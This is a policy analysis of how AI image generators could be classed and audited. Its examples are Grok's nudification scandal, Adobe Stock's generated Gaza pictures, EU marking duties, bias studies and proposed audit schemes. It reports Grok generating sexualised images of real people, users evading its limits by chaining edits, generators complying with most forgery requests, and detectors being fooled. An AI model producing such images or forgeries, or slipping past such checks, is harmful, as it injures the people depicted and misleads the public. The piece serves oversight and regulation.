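National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. As late as June, a national regulator said the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

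Testing the safeguards is also legally difficult, because a tester who gets past a filter against child abuse material produces that material. The European Parliament and Council intended the ban to allow such tests, but only where national law gives the tester a defence. An auditor working in several countries would have to check each country's law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky points out. A nudification app with annual sales of €500,000 would therefore risk at most €35,000. Removal from the app stores would probably hurt its business more. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that officials have used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their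 services.

### How much the platform mattered

On X, the photograph, the image generator and the audience were all in one place. Someone using a private app would have had to save the photograph, upload it and find somewhere to show the result. Many people wouldn't have bothered, and fewer strangers would have seen the pictures.

The new editing function may not have required a change to the model. If so, an audit of the model would have produced the same results in November 2025 as in January, even though the danger had grown greatly in between. This is a strong argument for auditing the product in its setting, and for doing so before a new function goes live.

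Grok's image model could undress people in images wherever xAI offered it. After 9 January, someone who didn't want to pay for Grok on X could use the website instead. A strict audit for X and a light one for the app would have encouraged users to switch, and they could still have posted the results on X. Safeguards against this kind of harm have to work everywhere the model is available. An auditor could test them by sending the same requests through X, the app and the developer interface and comparing the results.

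The people harmed by Grok's images were mostly not the people using it, which weakens two ideas from device law. COCIR wanted lighter classes for medical software if a professional oversees the output, but on X the first person to see an image was often the user who had asked for it and was satisfied with it. The IVDR requires makers of home tests to show that lay people can understand the result. A similar requirement for image generators would not prevent this harm, because a user who wants to humiliate someone already understands the image.

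Incident reports are also less reliable when the victim isn't a user. A patient usually knows she has an implant, whereas a woman may not know that a fake picture of her exists. The DSA lets anyone report illegal content, even without an account, but she has to find the picture first. Regulators would learn more by regularly sampling the pictures, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, though they would need access to private apps to sample pictures made there.

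According to Vergnolle, internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Notified bodies already check whether a device maker has enough qualified staff. An auditor who made the same check at xAI could have raised the alarm before X launched the editing function, without examining individual pictures.

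## Generated images that leave the setting they were made for

Grok's users mostly made and showed their pictures in the same place, but other generated pictures are used elsewhere. In autumn 2023, several websites illustrated the war in Gaza with a picture of an explosion that never happened. The picture came from Adobe Stock, an online library that sells photographs and illustrations. Adobe's site labelled it as AI-generated, but the websites showed it without that label.

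### Who made, sold and used the Gaza pictures

According to Vice's *Adobe Is Selling AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel*, users of Adobe's library submitted the pictures it sold and had presumably generated them too. TechSpot's *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock* reports that a contributor received 33 per cent of the price, or between 33 cents and $26.40 a download.

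The Australian news site Crikey broke the story in early November. It found the image of the explosion, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI", at the top of a search for Palestine. A handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters had used the image without saying that it was generated. Later that month, The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They're AI fakes* (2023) reported that a search for "Gaza" returned about 13,000 pictures, more than 3,000 of them labelled as AI. Several others near the top of the results looked generated but lacked the label that Adobe's rules required.

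Pixel Envy's *So Far, A.I.-Generated Images of Current Events Seem Rare in News Stories* searched the web for copies of popular generated pictures from the library and found no major publisher passing one off as a photograph of a current event. Some reports had implied that newsrooms were mistaking these pictures for real ones. A few of the pages with the generated picture of an explosion in Gaza were referring to an article that had used it to show how realistic such pictures can look.

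The search did find some mistakes. Now Habersham, a small news site in the US state of Georgia, illustrated an opinion piece with a generated war picture. Its publisher replaced the picture and said the staff had overlooked the AI label. Generated pictures of fires, floods or storms appeared without a label in the Sheffield Telegraph, on the French science site Futura and on a page of the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science. Some of the pictures were also for sale in other libraries with no AI label, so even a careful buyer there might have had no warning.

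This is good evidence that the problem was rare in established news media in 2023. It is weaker evidence about reuse in general, because a web search doesn't reach private messages or closed groups.

Adobe's first defence resembled the idea of intended purpose in device law. The company told The Washington Post that it meant the pictures as conceptual illustrations, not as photojournalism. Buyers who filtered the library for editorial pictures didn't see them, but a news site could search without the filter.

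Adobe then made four changes, which Đuđić, in *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events*, quotes in full:

- Contributors may no longer give a generated picture a title that implies a real newsworthy event.
- Customers may not use stock pictures in news or commentary to mislead people.
- Adobe would label generated pictures more clearly before purchase.
- It planned to attach a digital record of AI use to each downloaded file.

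Adobe's *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines* (2023) announced the title ban to contributors on 22 November, and it is still in force. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* now extend it to keywords and prompts. The ban probably prevents some honest mistakes, since an editor in a hurry who searches for "Gaza" should no longer find a generated explosion. But someone can still buy a picture called "ruined city" and caption it "Gaza". Only the fourth change could still apply to a picture after it left the library.

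### From a slide show to a railway bridge

A generated image can leave its original setting when someone reposts it. The actress Rosie O'Donnell posted a picture on Instagram of a Palestinian mother with three children on a street full of rubbish. The Washington Post traced it to a TikTok slide show called "The Super Mom", which had 1.3 million views and whose creator had used Microsoft's Bing to make variations on a single real photograph. O'Donnell added a caption about the bombing of Gaza, which presented a sentimental picture as evidence of a war. She told a follower that the picture was real, but later deleted it.

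In December 2025, after a small earthquake, an apparently AI-generated image on social media seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted traffic at night until staff had inspected the bridge and found it intact, delaying about 30 trains. The same image would have caused no disruption if it had been used only in a disaster film's storyboard.

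*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) argues that the stakes of a generated image depend on what somebody claims it is. A generated document may be a harmless template until someone presents it as proof of payment, and a generated portrait may be a fictional character until someone opens an account with it. People usually make these claims after the provider's work has ended.

### Why a class based on the setting can miss the harm

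The argument against classing image generators only by deployment setting has four steps:

1. A regulator who sets the class by the setting assumes that harm arises where people use the product.
2. For most devices this is true. A metal clip can hurt only the patient who has it inside them.
3. An image generator leaves behind a file that anyone can copy into many other settings at once, at almost no cost.
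4. The generator's setting therefore determines the risk of the first use, but not the risk of later ones.

Suppose one company sells a tool for making advertisements and another sells a tool for newsrooms.

| Invented figures | Advertising tool | Newsroom tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures a year | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that mislead people on reuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Misleading pictures a year | 100 | 20 |

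The advertising tool, though used in a "low-risk" setting, produces five times as many misleading pictures as the newsroom tool. An audit that halved the number would prevent 50 cases at the advertising company but only 10 at the newsroom company. Most people would still put the newsroom tool in the higher class, because each of its pictures is a hundred times as likely to mislead.

This result assumes that all cases are equally bad. People tend to believe a picture from a newsroom, and other outlets may copy it, so one newsroom case could easily do more than five times the damage of a misused advertisement. The newsroom tool would then be the more harmful one. The result also depends on volume, since a newsroom tool that made 10,000 pictures a year would produce as many cases as the advertising tool.

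A device's class also does not depend on how many are sold. A pacemaker is in class III whether its maker sells 200 or 200,000, because each patient deserves the same protection. That reasoning works less well for reused images, where the people at risk never chose the product. For them, the total number of misleading images matters more than the risk of a single one.

Nobody seems to have measured the real rates. The Adobe case shows that reuse happens, but nobody counted all the copies, so the "1 in 10,000" is still an invented figure. The argument also doesn't apply to every generator. The setting is a good guide to the risk of a synthetic CT, which seldom leaves the radiotherapy department, but a poor guide for tools whose main purpose is to make pictures for publication.

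### Doctors also use devices off-label

Defenders of the device model could reply that medicine has the same problem. Devices are often used off-label, meaning for a purpose the maker never stated, and a device's class does not reflect this. Defenders could argue that if regulators accept this for devices, they should also accept it for generated images.

| | Device used off-label | Generated picture reused |
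|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually a doctor, who knows the patient and answers for the choice | Anyone who can copy a file, perhaps without knowing it is artificial |
| Who is affected | One patient at a time | Everyone who sees a copy, and anyone it shows |
| What others can trace | The product, through its code and the medical records | Sometimes the generator, rarely the path of the copies |
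| Who notices and reports harm | The patient or doctor, who can alert the maker or the authorities | Perhaps nobody, because the picture works only if viewers believe it |

The first row of the table matters most. A surgeon who places a gut clip in a brain could lose their licence. The publisher of Now Habersham made an honest mistake with a picture, while an anonymous user who spreads a fake image of an explosion risks very little.

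The contrast is weaker for devices that lay people buy, because no doctor is responsible when a customer orders a professional stool test online or wears a brain stimulator for longer than the manual allows. Even then, the misuse mainly endangers the customer.

Device makers also generally have to follow up their products' clinical performance after sale. Under Annex XIV of the MDR, their plan for this must include looking for systematic misuse or off-label use, to check whether the stated use is still correct. If hundreds of surgeons put the gut clip in brains, the maker should find out and reconsider the clip's stated use.

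Providers of image generators could search the web for copies of a sample of their pictures, as Pixel Envy did over a few evenings. Adobe changed its rules only after users and journalists complained. A duty to look for reuse would probably have uncovered the mislabelled war pictures sooner, because a search for "Gaza" was enough to find them.

### How device law traces a product

Almost every medical device in the EU needs a unique device identifier (UDI), a code on its label and packaging. The first part identifies the maker and the model. The second identifies the production unit, for instance by lot number, serial number or expiry date. If one lot of the clip turned out to be brittle, the maker could announce the lot number and hospitals could search their shelves and records for it.

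EU law requires hospitals to store the codes of class III implants. For other devices, member states must encourage hospitals to do this and may require it. A clip sold only for gut surgery is in class IIb, so EU law itself wouldn't oblige a hospital to store its code, even if a surgeon had put it in a brain. The operation notes would normally still mention the clip, but the formal system is weaker when a device is used off-label.

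Software has UDIs too. A change that affects a program's performance, safety or purpose requires a new model code, while a bug fix requires only a new production code. This would be a useful precedent for image generators, because if one version tended to add a real news agency's logo to its pictures, investigators would want to know which pictures it had made.

A UDI identifies the product, not the patient. A mark on a picture could likewise identify the generator without naming the user, which matters to satirists and people under repressive governments.

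### What Article 50 requires

The closest equivalent for pictures is Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect its artificial origin. The duty doesn't depend on the deployment setting, so it covers advertising tools as well as newsroom tools. It exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the original.

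New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that pictures already circulating before 2 August need no mark, though the Commission recommends adding one where feasible. The Gaza pictures of 2023 can therefore circulate unmarked indefinitely.

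A code of practice drafted by independent experts fills in the details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission explains that companies that don't sign must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026). Adobe and xAI are not on the Commission's list, but they must still comply with Article 50.

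The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires two kinds of mark on each picture. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the Commission, explains how these marks work.

Signed metadata is information stored in an image file with a digital signature. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. Software using this format computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It stores the hash with a note on how the picture was made and signs both digitally. Anyone can then check whether the picture and the note are unchanged, unless someone has deleted the metadata.

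The second is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Because it is part of the picture, it remains when the metadata disappears, but it usually holds much less information than metadata does.

One mark is enough only for certain physical products that operate in a closed environment and prevent their output from leaving it. Because this exception depends on whether a picture can leave the setting it was made for, Bontcheva and colleagues treat reuse as a reason for stricter duties, which the device classes have no way of doing.

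The compulsory mark contains much less information than a UDI. It only has to show that AI generated or altered the picture. The names of the system and provider and the model's version number are optional. In practice, the signature, or which detector recognises the mark, may reveal the company. But many companies will rely on a watermark built in by the underlying model's developer, so the same mark could appear on pictures from an advertising tool and a newsroom tool. An investigator would then learn which model made a picture, but not the setting it was made for.

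The duty to tell the public also has a gap. Deployers who create a deepfake, which includes a realistic picture of an event that never happened, must disclose that it is artificial. A blog that buys a finished picture from a library hasn't used the AI system, so on a plain reading it isn't a deployer and has no duty to disclose. The contributor's disclosure in the library may then be the last one the law requires.

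### How often the marks survive

Social media are a hard test for Content Credentials because platforms copy and compress almost everything. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a generated video with Content Credentials to several platforms. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to click on the description to read this. Fritz attributes the loss of metadata partly to privacy and partly to storage costs, since a set of credentials often exceeds 10 kilobytes.

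Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a March 2026 test of how platforms labelled more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures, or 14 per cent. In an earlier test, in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

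A platform may leave an image unlabelled even when its mark is intact, because the platform can read the mark and show nothing, or fail to interpret another company's format. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the body that maintains a common standard for photo metadata, gives examples from the March test. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But Instagram, which Meta owns, labelled some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. At least part of the failure is therefore poor coordination, which companies could fix without new technology.

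Watermarks do much better in technical tests. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists a detection rate above 99 per cent after common edits for SynthID-Image, Google's watermark. The rate for another method, Stable Signature, stayed above 90 per cent after heavy cropping. These figures are for ordinary handling, but a determined attacker with full access to the system can defeat any watermark.

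Watermarks can survive on far more images than platforms label. If all 100 misleading pictures from the invented advertising tool had a watermark that survived 99 per cent of the time, a detector would recognise 99 of them. If all 100 were posted on Instagram, and Instagram labelled them at the rate Indicator found, about 14 would have a label.

The code requires each provider to offer a free detector, but someone who finds a suspicious picture has to guess which provider's detector to try. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six and fooled all but one of them, though many of the systems still had until December to comply. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the picture that points to the right detector.

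Not every provider had two layers of marks yet. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, checked files from several generators before uploading them. OpenAI's picture had both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. Grok's had Content Credentials but neither a visible watermark nor SynthID, and Meta's had only a simple metadata tag. Grok and Meta may have used watermarks that the checks couldn't detect.

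Combining the watermark with the credentials could solve part of the problem. The watermark can point to a copy of the credentials on a server, so a detector can recover them after a platform deletes the metadata. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that a Microsoft team considers this one of the few ways to reach high confidence. Of the 60 combinations of methods and conditions the team modelled, 20 reached that level. Some combinations are much more common than others, so this proportion isn't a success rate for real pictures.

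Even a perfect mark has limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Content Credentials are evidence only when present, since most real photographs also lack them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) adds that the system relies on websites preserving the metadata and on users cooperating, which people who want to deceive won't do. They can also put a forged watermark on a genuine photograph, and a government could then dismiss a real picture of a bombed hospital as AI-generated.

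The code requires marks to withstand screenshots, compression, cropping, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. But it sets no minimum score, and providers report results from their own tests until recognised ones exist. They can choose whether to invite outside experts. This is close to self-declaration for class I medical devices, although authorities can demand the documentation and access to the detector.

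An outside auditor could run a better test in a few days. They could generate a thousand pictures, then crop, screenshot and compress them, post them on the main platforms, download them and count how many the provider's detector still recognises. They should also run the detector on genuine press photographs. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 of these as generated, a picture agency that checked 50,000 real photographs a month would get about 50 false alarms.

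## One image model in five settings: testing the device rules and the alternatives

Imagine a developer that licenses one image model to five customers. An advertising studio makes posters with it, a stock library sells pictures from it, and a social platform lets users alter photographs with it. A police force uses it to make likenesses of suspects, and a hospital uses it to illustrate leaflets for patients. A mistake that is trivial for one customer can be serious for another, so an auditor would start in a different place each time:

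| Setting | Who sees the picture before it goes out | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising studio | A designer and the client | Stereotyping |
| Stock library | The contributor, and perhaps a moderator | False evidence, likeness to real people |
| Social platform | Often only the user who asked for it | Sexual content, likeness to real people |
| Police force | The artist and a detective | Likeness to innocent people |
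| Hospital leaflets | A nurse or doctor, if the hospital insists on it | Factual error |

### Stereotypes in advertisements, errors in leaflets

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download, to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. The prompts used five neutral wordings, such as "a headshot of a surgeon". A program that estimates sex from faces classified 76.4 per cent of the pictures as showing men. If the pictures had matched the American workforce in those jobs, with each job counting equally, about half would have shown men. Women hold 48 per cent of scientists' jobs but appeared in only 1 to 18 per cent of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model.

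The newest version was the least skewed, at 70.1 per cent men, but the one before it was the most skewed, at 81.0 per cent. An auditor therefore can't assume that an update keeps or improves an earlier result. The share of men also depended on the wording of the request, especially in the newer models. A studio should therefore test the model with requests its own designers would write. All four models are fairly old. In a small comparison over five jobs, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 produced 68.5 per cent men, against 84.5 per cent for the Stable Diffusion models.

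A hospital needs pictures of patients as well as workers. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) generated 9,060 pictures of people with 29 diseases, and raters judged each person's age, sex, weight and ethnicity. In Adobe Firefly's pictures, 87 per cent of the patients were White, compared with 20 per cent in the real-world data. Some generators also showed women with prostate cancer and men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy.

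Wiegand and colleagues suspect that developers caused the second kind of error by trying to correct the first. Adjusting a model to show men and women equally often may improve an advertisement for engineers but spoil a leaflet about the prostate. This is a good reason to vary the tests with the setting, because the same adjustment could make the model pass in the studio and fail in the hospital.

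Anatomy is a harder problem. Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, asked six generators for 50 labelled pictures of each of five common hand operations. Three graders with medical training found invented anatomy in 1,497 of the 1,500 pictures. Four of the generators nevertheless scored almost full marks for detail and clarity. A patient would have little reason to doubt such a picture, although nobody asked patients in this study.

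Newer models still make mistakes. *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* tested GPT-5 and Gemini on making images of children's brains and spines for teaching radiology, and most reviewers accepted only 8.6 per cent of them. That task demands much more accuracy than drawing a knee for a leaflet. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of science illustrations, gave the current GPT Image 2 an average of 0.66 out of 1 for following instructions and 0.70 for precision. A hospital can probably use such a model if someone who knows the anatomy checks every picture, so the auditor's main job would be to find out whether those checks happen.

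Because experts are expensive, auditors may use another AI model to do the grading. If they do, they should have experts regrade a sample. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review from September 2026, describes a study of eye surgery illustrations in which ChatGPT-4o rated AI-made pictures more favourably than people did.

### Faces of suspects

The police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used ChatGPT to make pictures of suspects in two cases. According to Police1, an artist still interviews the witness and draws a sketch by hand, and the AI then makes it look more realistic. ABC15's *Goodyear police release AI image of suspect accused of grabbing student* reports that the department hopes the technique will help solve complex cases. Neither picture had led to an arrest when Phoenix New Times published *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts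 have doubts*.

The department says the pictures get more attention than ordinary sketches, which helps when detectives need tips. But a realistic picture looks more certain than a pencil sketch, even though the model has to add skin, hair and shadows that the witness may never have described. An expert cited in Phoenix New Times (2025) worries that the public will be overconfident, and that an innocent person may share the features the AI emphasised. The newspaper compared the first suspect picture with an AI-generated action figure of the department's sketch artist, which the department had posted the day before.

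A label saying "AI-generated" would help, because people are bad at spotting AI-generated images on their own. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised faces made with ChatGPT as artificial only about 20 per cent of the time. The label wouldn't show which features came from the witness, but the police could publish the original sketch beside the picture, which costs nothing.

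An auditor could also measure the danger directly. Volunteers would see either the sketch or the AI version, then look for the person among photographs of the real suspect and similar-looking people. If the AI version led to more wrong choices without more right ones, the police should stop using it. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* (Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with more than 450 people. The researchers placed generated faces beside a suspect's in a photo line-up and found that the suspect neither stood out nor disappeared among them. The experiment tested a tool with a different purpose, but it shows that such a test is practical.

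A model can also reproduce a face it learned in training. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, found a way to test for this without access to the training data or a photograph of the person:

1. Ask the model for four pictures of someone by name.
2. Measure how similar the four faces are with face-recognition software. A model that knows the person tends to draw the same face each time, whereas a model that doesn't know them invents a new one.
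3. Repeat the test with a slightly altered name, such as "Jolie Fuster" instead of "Jodie Foster", and compare.

Alper and colleagues tried this on 1,269 public figures and four models. They combined the method with a comparison against faces generated for other names. On the model where the method worked best, the combination distinguished real names from altered ones 79 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time for the more famous half of the figures. The method would suit the stock library, where a contributor might type a celebrity's name. It wouldn't help much on the platform, where users upload the victim's photograph, and the police couldn't use it to check whether an invented face happens to look like a neighbour of the suspect.

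### Sexual pictures and false evidence

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) tested Grok's safeguards from outside in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, using about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X. They collected these between 19 February and 27 March 2026, starting five weeks after X announced its limits on pictures of real people. Grok made a picture in about 51,000 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised pictures of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of those retrieved. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown, the share was 2.94 per cent.

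X's restrictions didn't stop the practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's January estimate was much higher, but it used a broader definition, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restrictions helped.

Fontana and colleagues found that in three quarters of the confirmed conversations, users combined at least two kinds of change, such as a different outfit and a different pose. Each step can look harmless, so an auditor should test whole conversations as well as single requests. They also found that nine users were responsible for about 20 per cent of the cases. A model audit can't discover that a platform leaves such accounts open, because that is a failure of the company's procedures.

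For a stock library, what someone can do with a picture may matter more than whether it shows nudity or blood, since a forged receipt shows neither. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm, including fake records, imitations of official notices and posters with dangerous medical advice. They sent them to 11 recent image generators, which refused 2.45 per cent on average. GPT Image 2, the strictest, refused 5.38 per cent (36 requests). The more capable generators also tended to make more useful forgeries, so this risk may grow as models improve.

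Existing filters would miss most of these pictures. The best ready-made detector recognised 44 per cent of the harmful pictures in a test set, and the worst 1.6 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 check separately what each picture showed, whether it could do harm and whether the design supported that harm. This method caught 90.8 per cent of the harmful pictures and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless ones. With a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, so a library that received 100,000 harmless pictures a month might wrongly reject up to 1,500. That seems tolerable if a person reviews the rejections.

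### What the three device principles would do

Suppose a regulator had three classes for image generators. In the low class, the provider checks its own product. In the middle class, an outside auditor examines samples, and in the high class the auditor examines every version before release. The regulator could borrow one of three principles from device law: class a product by its declared purpose, class it by its most critical use, or exclude general-purpose tools. Device law counts only the critical uses a maker has specified. A general model's provider specifies almost none, so here the second principle covers any foreseeable use.

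| Setting | Declared purpose | Most critical use | General-purpose tools excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising studio | Low | High | No audit |
| Stock library | Low | High | No audit |
| Social platform | Low, for "creative photo editing" | High | No audit |
| Police force | High for "likenesses of suspects", low for "improving drawings" | High | No audit, unless a company sells a special police version |
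| Hospital leaflets | Middle for "patient information", low for "office illustrations" | High | No audit, unless a company sells a special medical version |

Classing by declared purpose lets providers get into the low class by choosing their wording, as the maker of the German skin app did when it renamed its purpose. The platform is the worst example, because "creative photo editing" accurately describes a tool that also undresses people in photos. Still, a declared purpose gives the auditor something to test. An auditor would not think to count the tendons in a picture of a hand unless the provider had said that patients would learn from it.

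Classifying a model by its most critical use is harder to evade. It also reflects that a developer can't sell a model's good uses without its bad ones. But if every general model is in the top class, auditors can't use the class to decide which model deserves attention first. The studio would pay for an audit designed for police work, and auditors would probably face the same backlog as with diagnostic tests.

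Excluding general-purpose tools puts the responsibility on the company that makes a specific claim and usually knows the users. It also saves auditors from checking every drawing program in a hospital office. But many of the failures above come from the model itself. If it forges receipts on request, it will do so for all five customers, and the exclusion doesn't require anyone to check for this.

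Of the three, excluding general-purpose tools is probably the worst for image generators, because it leaves the one component that all the products share unaudited. Declared purpose is useful for deciding what to test, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether someone outside the company should do the testing.

### Separate audits for the company, the model and the application

*Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander and colleagues, proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines how the developer makes decisions and manages risks. A model audit tests the model before anyone builds a product on it. An application audit tests each product, including how it behaves after release. The proposal is for text models, but it fits the five customers well. The application audit would cover the nine persistent users on X, and the model audit would cover the forged receipts.

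The hardest part is auditing a model that has no fixed use. Mökander and colleagues suggest examining properties that don't depend on the use, such as gaps in the training data, or testing the model on many likely uses and combining the results. They recommend properties that matter to society, carry over into later products and are measurable with existing tools. How closely the model's images resemble real people and how readily it produces forged documents meet all three conditions. The share of women in its images of scientists is a less certain candidate, because it changes so much with the wording of the prompt.

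The proposal doesn't estimate what its audits would cost. Governance audits need access to staff, internal documents and training data, and there may be thousands of applications to audit. It also leaves open who should carry out the audits. The three layers work only if someone coordinates them, since an application auditor who never sees the model audit will repeat much of it. Mökander and colleagues want auditors and developers to collaborate, which makes it easier to get information, but after the PIP scandal one might prefer auditors who keep more distance from developers.

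### Levels of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It focuses on audits of the most capable AI systems and their developers.

| Level | Typical audit | What it still misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of testing, with some internal information | Intentional concealment, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
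| 2 | Months of testing, with staff interviews and deeper access | Long-running concealment, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including of the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 could be achieved immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have some interest in a growing market for audits, but they are unusually frank about what each level misses.

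Unlike device classes, these levels show how thoroughly the auditor investigated. A device certificate looks the same whether the auditor read documents for a week or searched the factory. Under this scheme, the report would have to state what the auditor could not have detected. PIP's auditor might have had to admit that it had ruled out carelessness but not fraud.

One level 2 check would be particularly useful for image generators. The auditor compares statistical "signatures" of the audited model and the one customers use, which can show whether the company submitted a special version for the audit. At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's word that the two are the same.

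The levels come with no rule for matching them to products. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the leading companies, which doesn't help decide whether a hospital's leaflets deserve more scrutiny than a poster. Small companies also couldn't afford the audits. A start-up with sales of $2 million would spend 15 to 30 per cent of that on a single level 1 audit.

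### Illinois audits the largest developers

Illinois uses the size of the developer to decide who must be audited. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law largely follows those in California and New York but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document their procedures to asking them to show that the procedures work, and compares this with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

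The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits from 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

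Size is easy to verify, and no company can avoid a size threshold by rewording its advertising. Covered companies could also afford the audits. Even a $1 million audit would cost such a company at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

But the law is nearly irrelevant to image generators. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for that framework and for its reports. The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. Sexual pictures, stereotypes and errors in leaflets don't count, so a developer could pass the audit every year while its model made fake nude pictures of real people.

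The legislators had other dangers in mind, so that isn't a mistake, but it means a regulator can copy the rules on independence and publication and would have to replace the threshold and the list of risks. Other American legislators are considering a different way to choose auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

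### A combined scheme, as an illustration

A regulator could combine the useful parts of these approaches. The following scheme is an illustration with invented thresholds. Nobody has tested it.

**A fixed audit of the model.** Every model that makes more than, say, a million pictures a month across all its products would get the same outside audit, whatever its declared purpose. The auditor would test whether the model produces sexual pictures of real people, known faces, forged documents or stereotypes, and whether the marks on its pictures survive ordinary copying. The results would go to every company that builds on the model and would lapse with each major new version. The regulator would assign the auditor, and the developer would pay a fixed fee.

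If this cost as much as a level 1 audit, five customers would split the $300,000 to $600,000 cost through the developer's prices instead of each paying that much. The auditor would also compare the tested model with the one on sale.

**An added audit by setting.** This would depend on facts that an outsider can verify:

- If members of the public can alter photographs of other people, or an authority uses the pictures in decisions about a particular person, an outside auditor examines the product before launch.
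- If people are likely to rely on the pictures as information, an outside auditor examines a sample every year.
- In all other settings, the company tests its own product.

**Checks on pictures in circulation.** A public body would regularly sample the model's pictures wherever they appear. It could move a product to a stricter audit if the results were bad, or to a lighter one if they stayed good.

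The five customers would then have these duties on top of the fixed audit:

| Setting | Added audit | Main test | Check on pictures in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising studio | By the studio itself | Stereotypes in its designers' usual requests | A yearly web search for reused copies |
| Stock library | Outside, yearly sample | Whether moderators stop fake news pictures and forged documents | A web search for copies without a label |
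| Social platform | Outside, before each major new function | Whole conversations from ordinary accounts, and what happens to repeat offenders | A random sample every three months |
| Police force | Outside, before first use | Wrong identifications by volunteers | A public list of every picture released, with the outcome |
| Hospital leaflets | Outside, yearly sample | Anatomy, and whether patients understand the picture | Recall of leaflets with errors |

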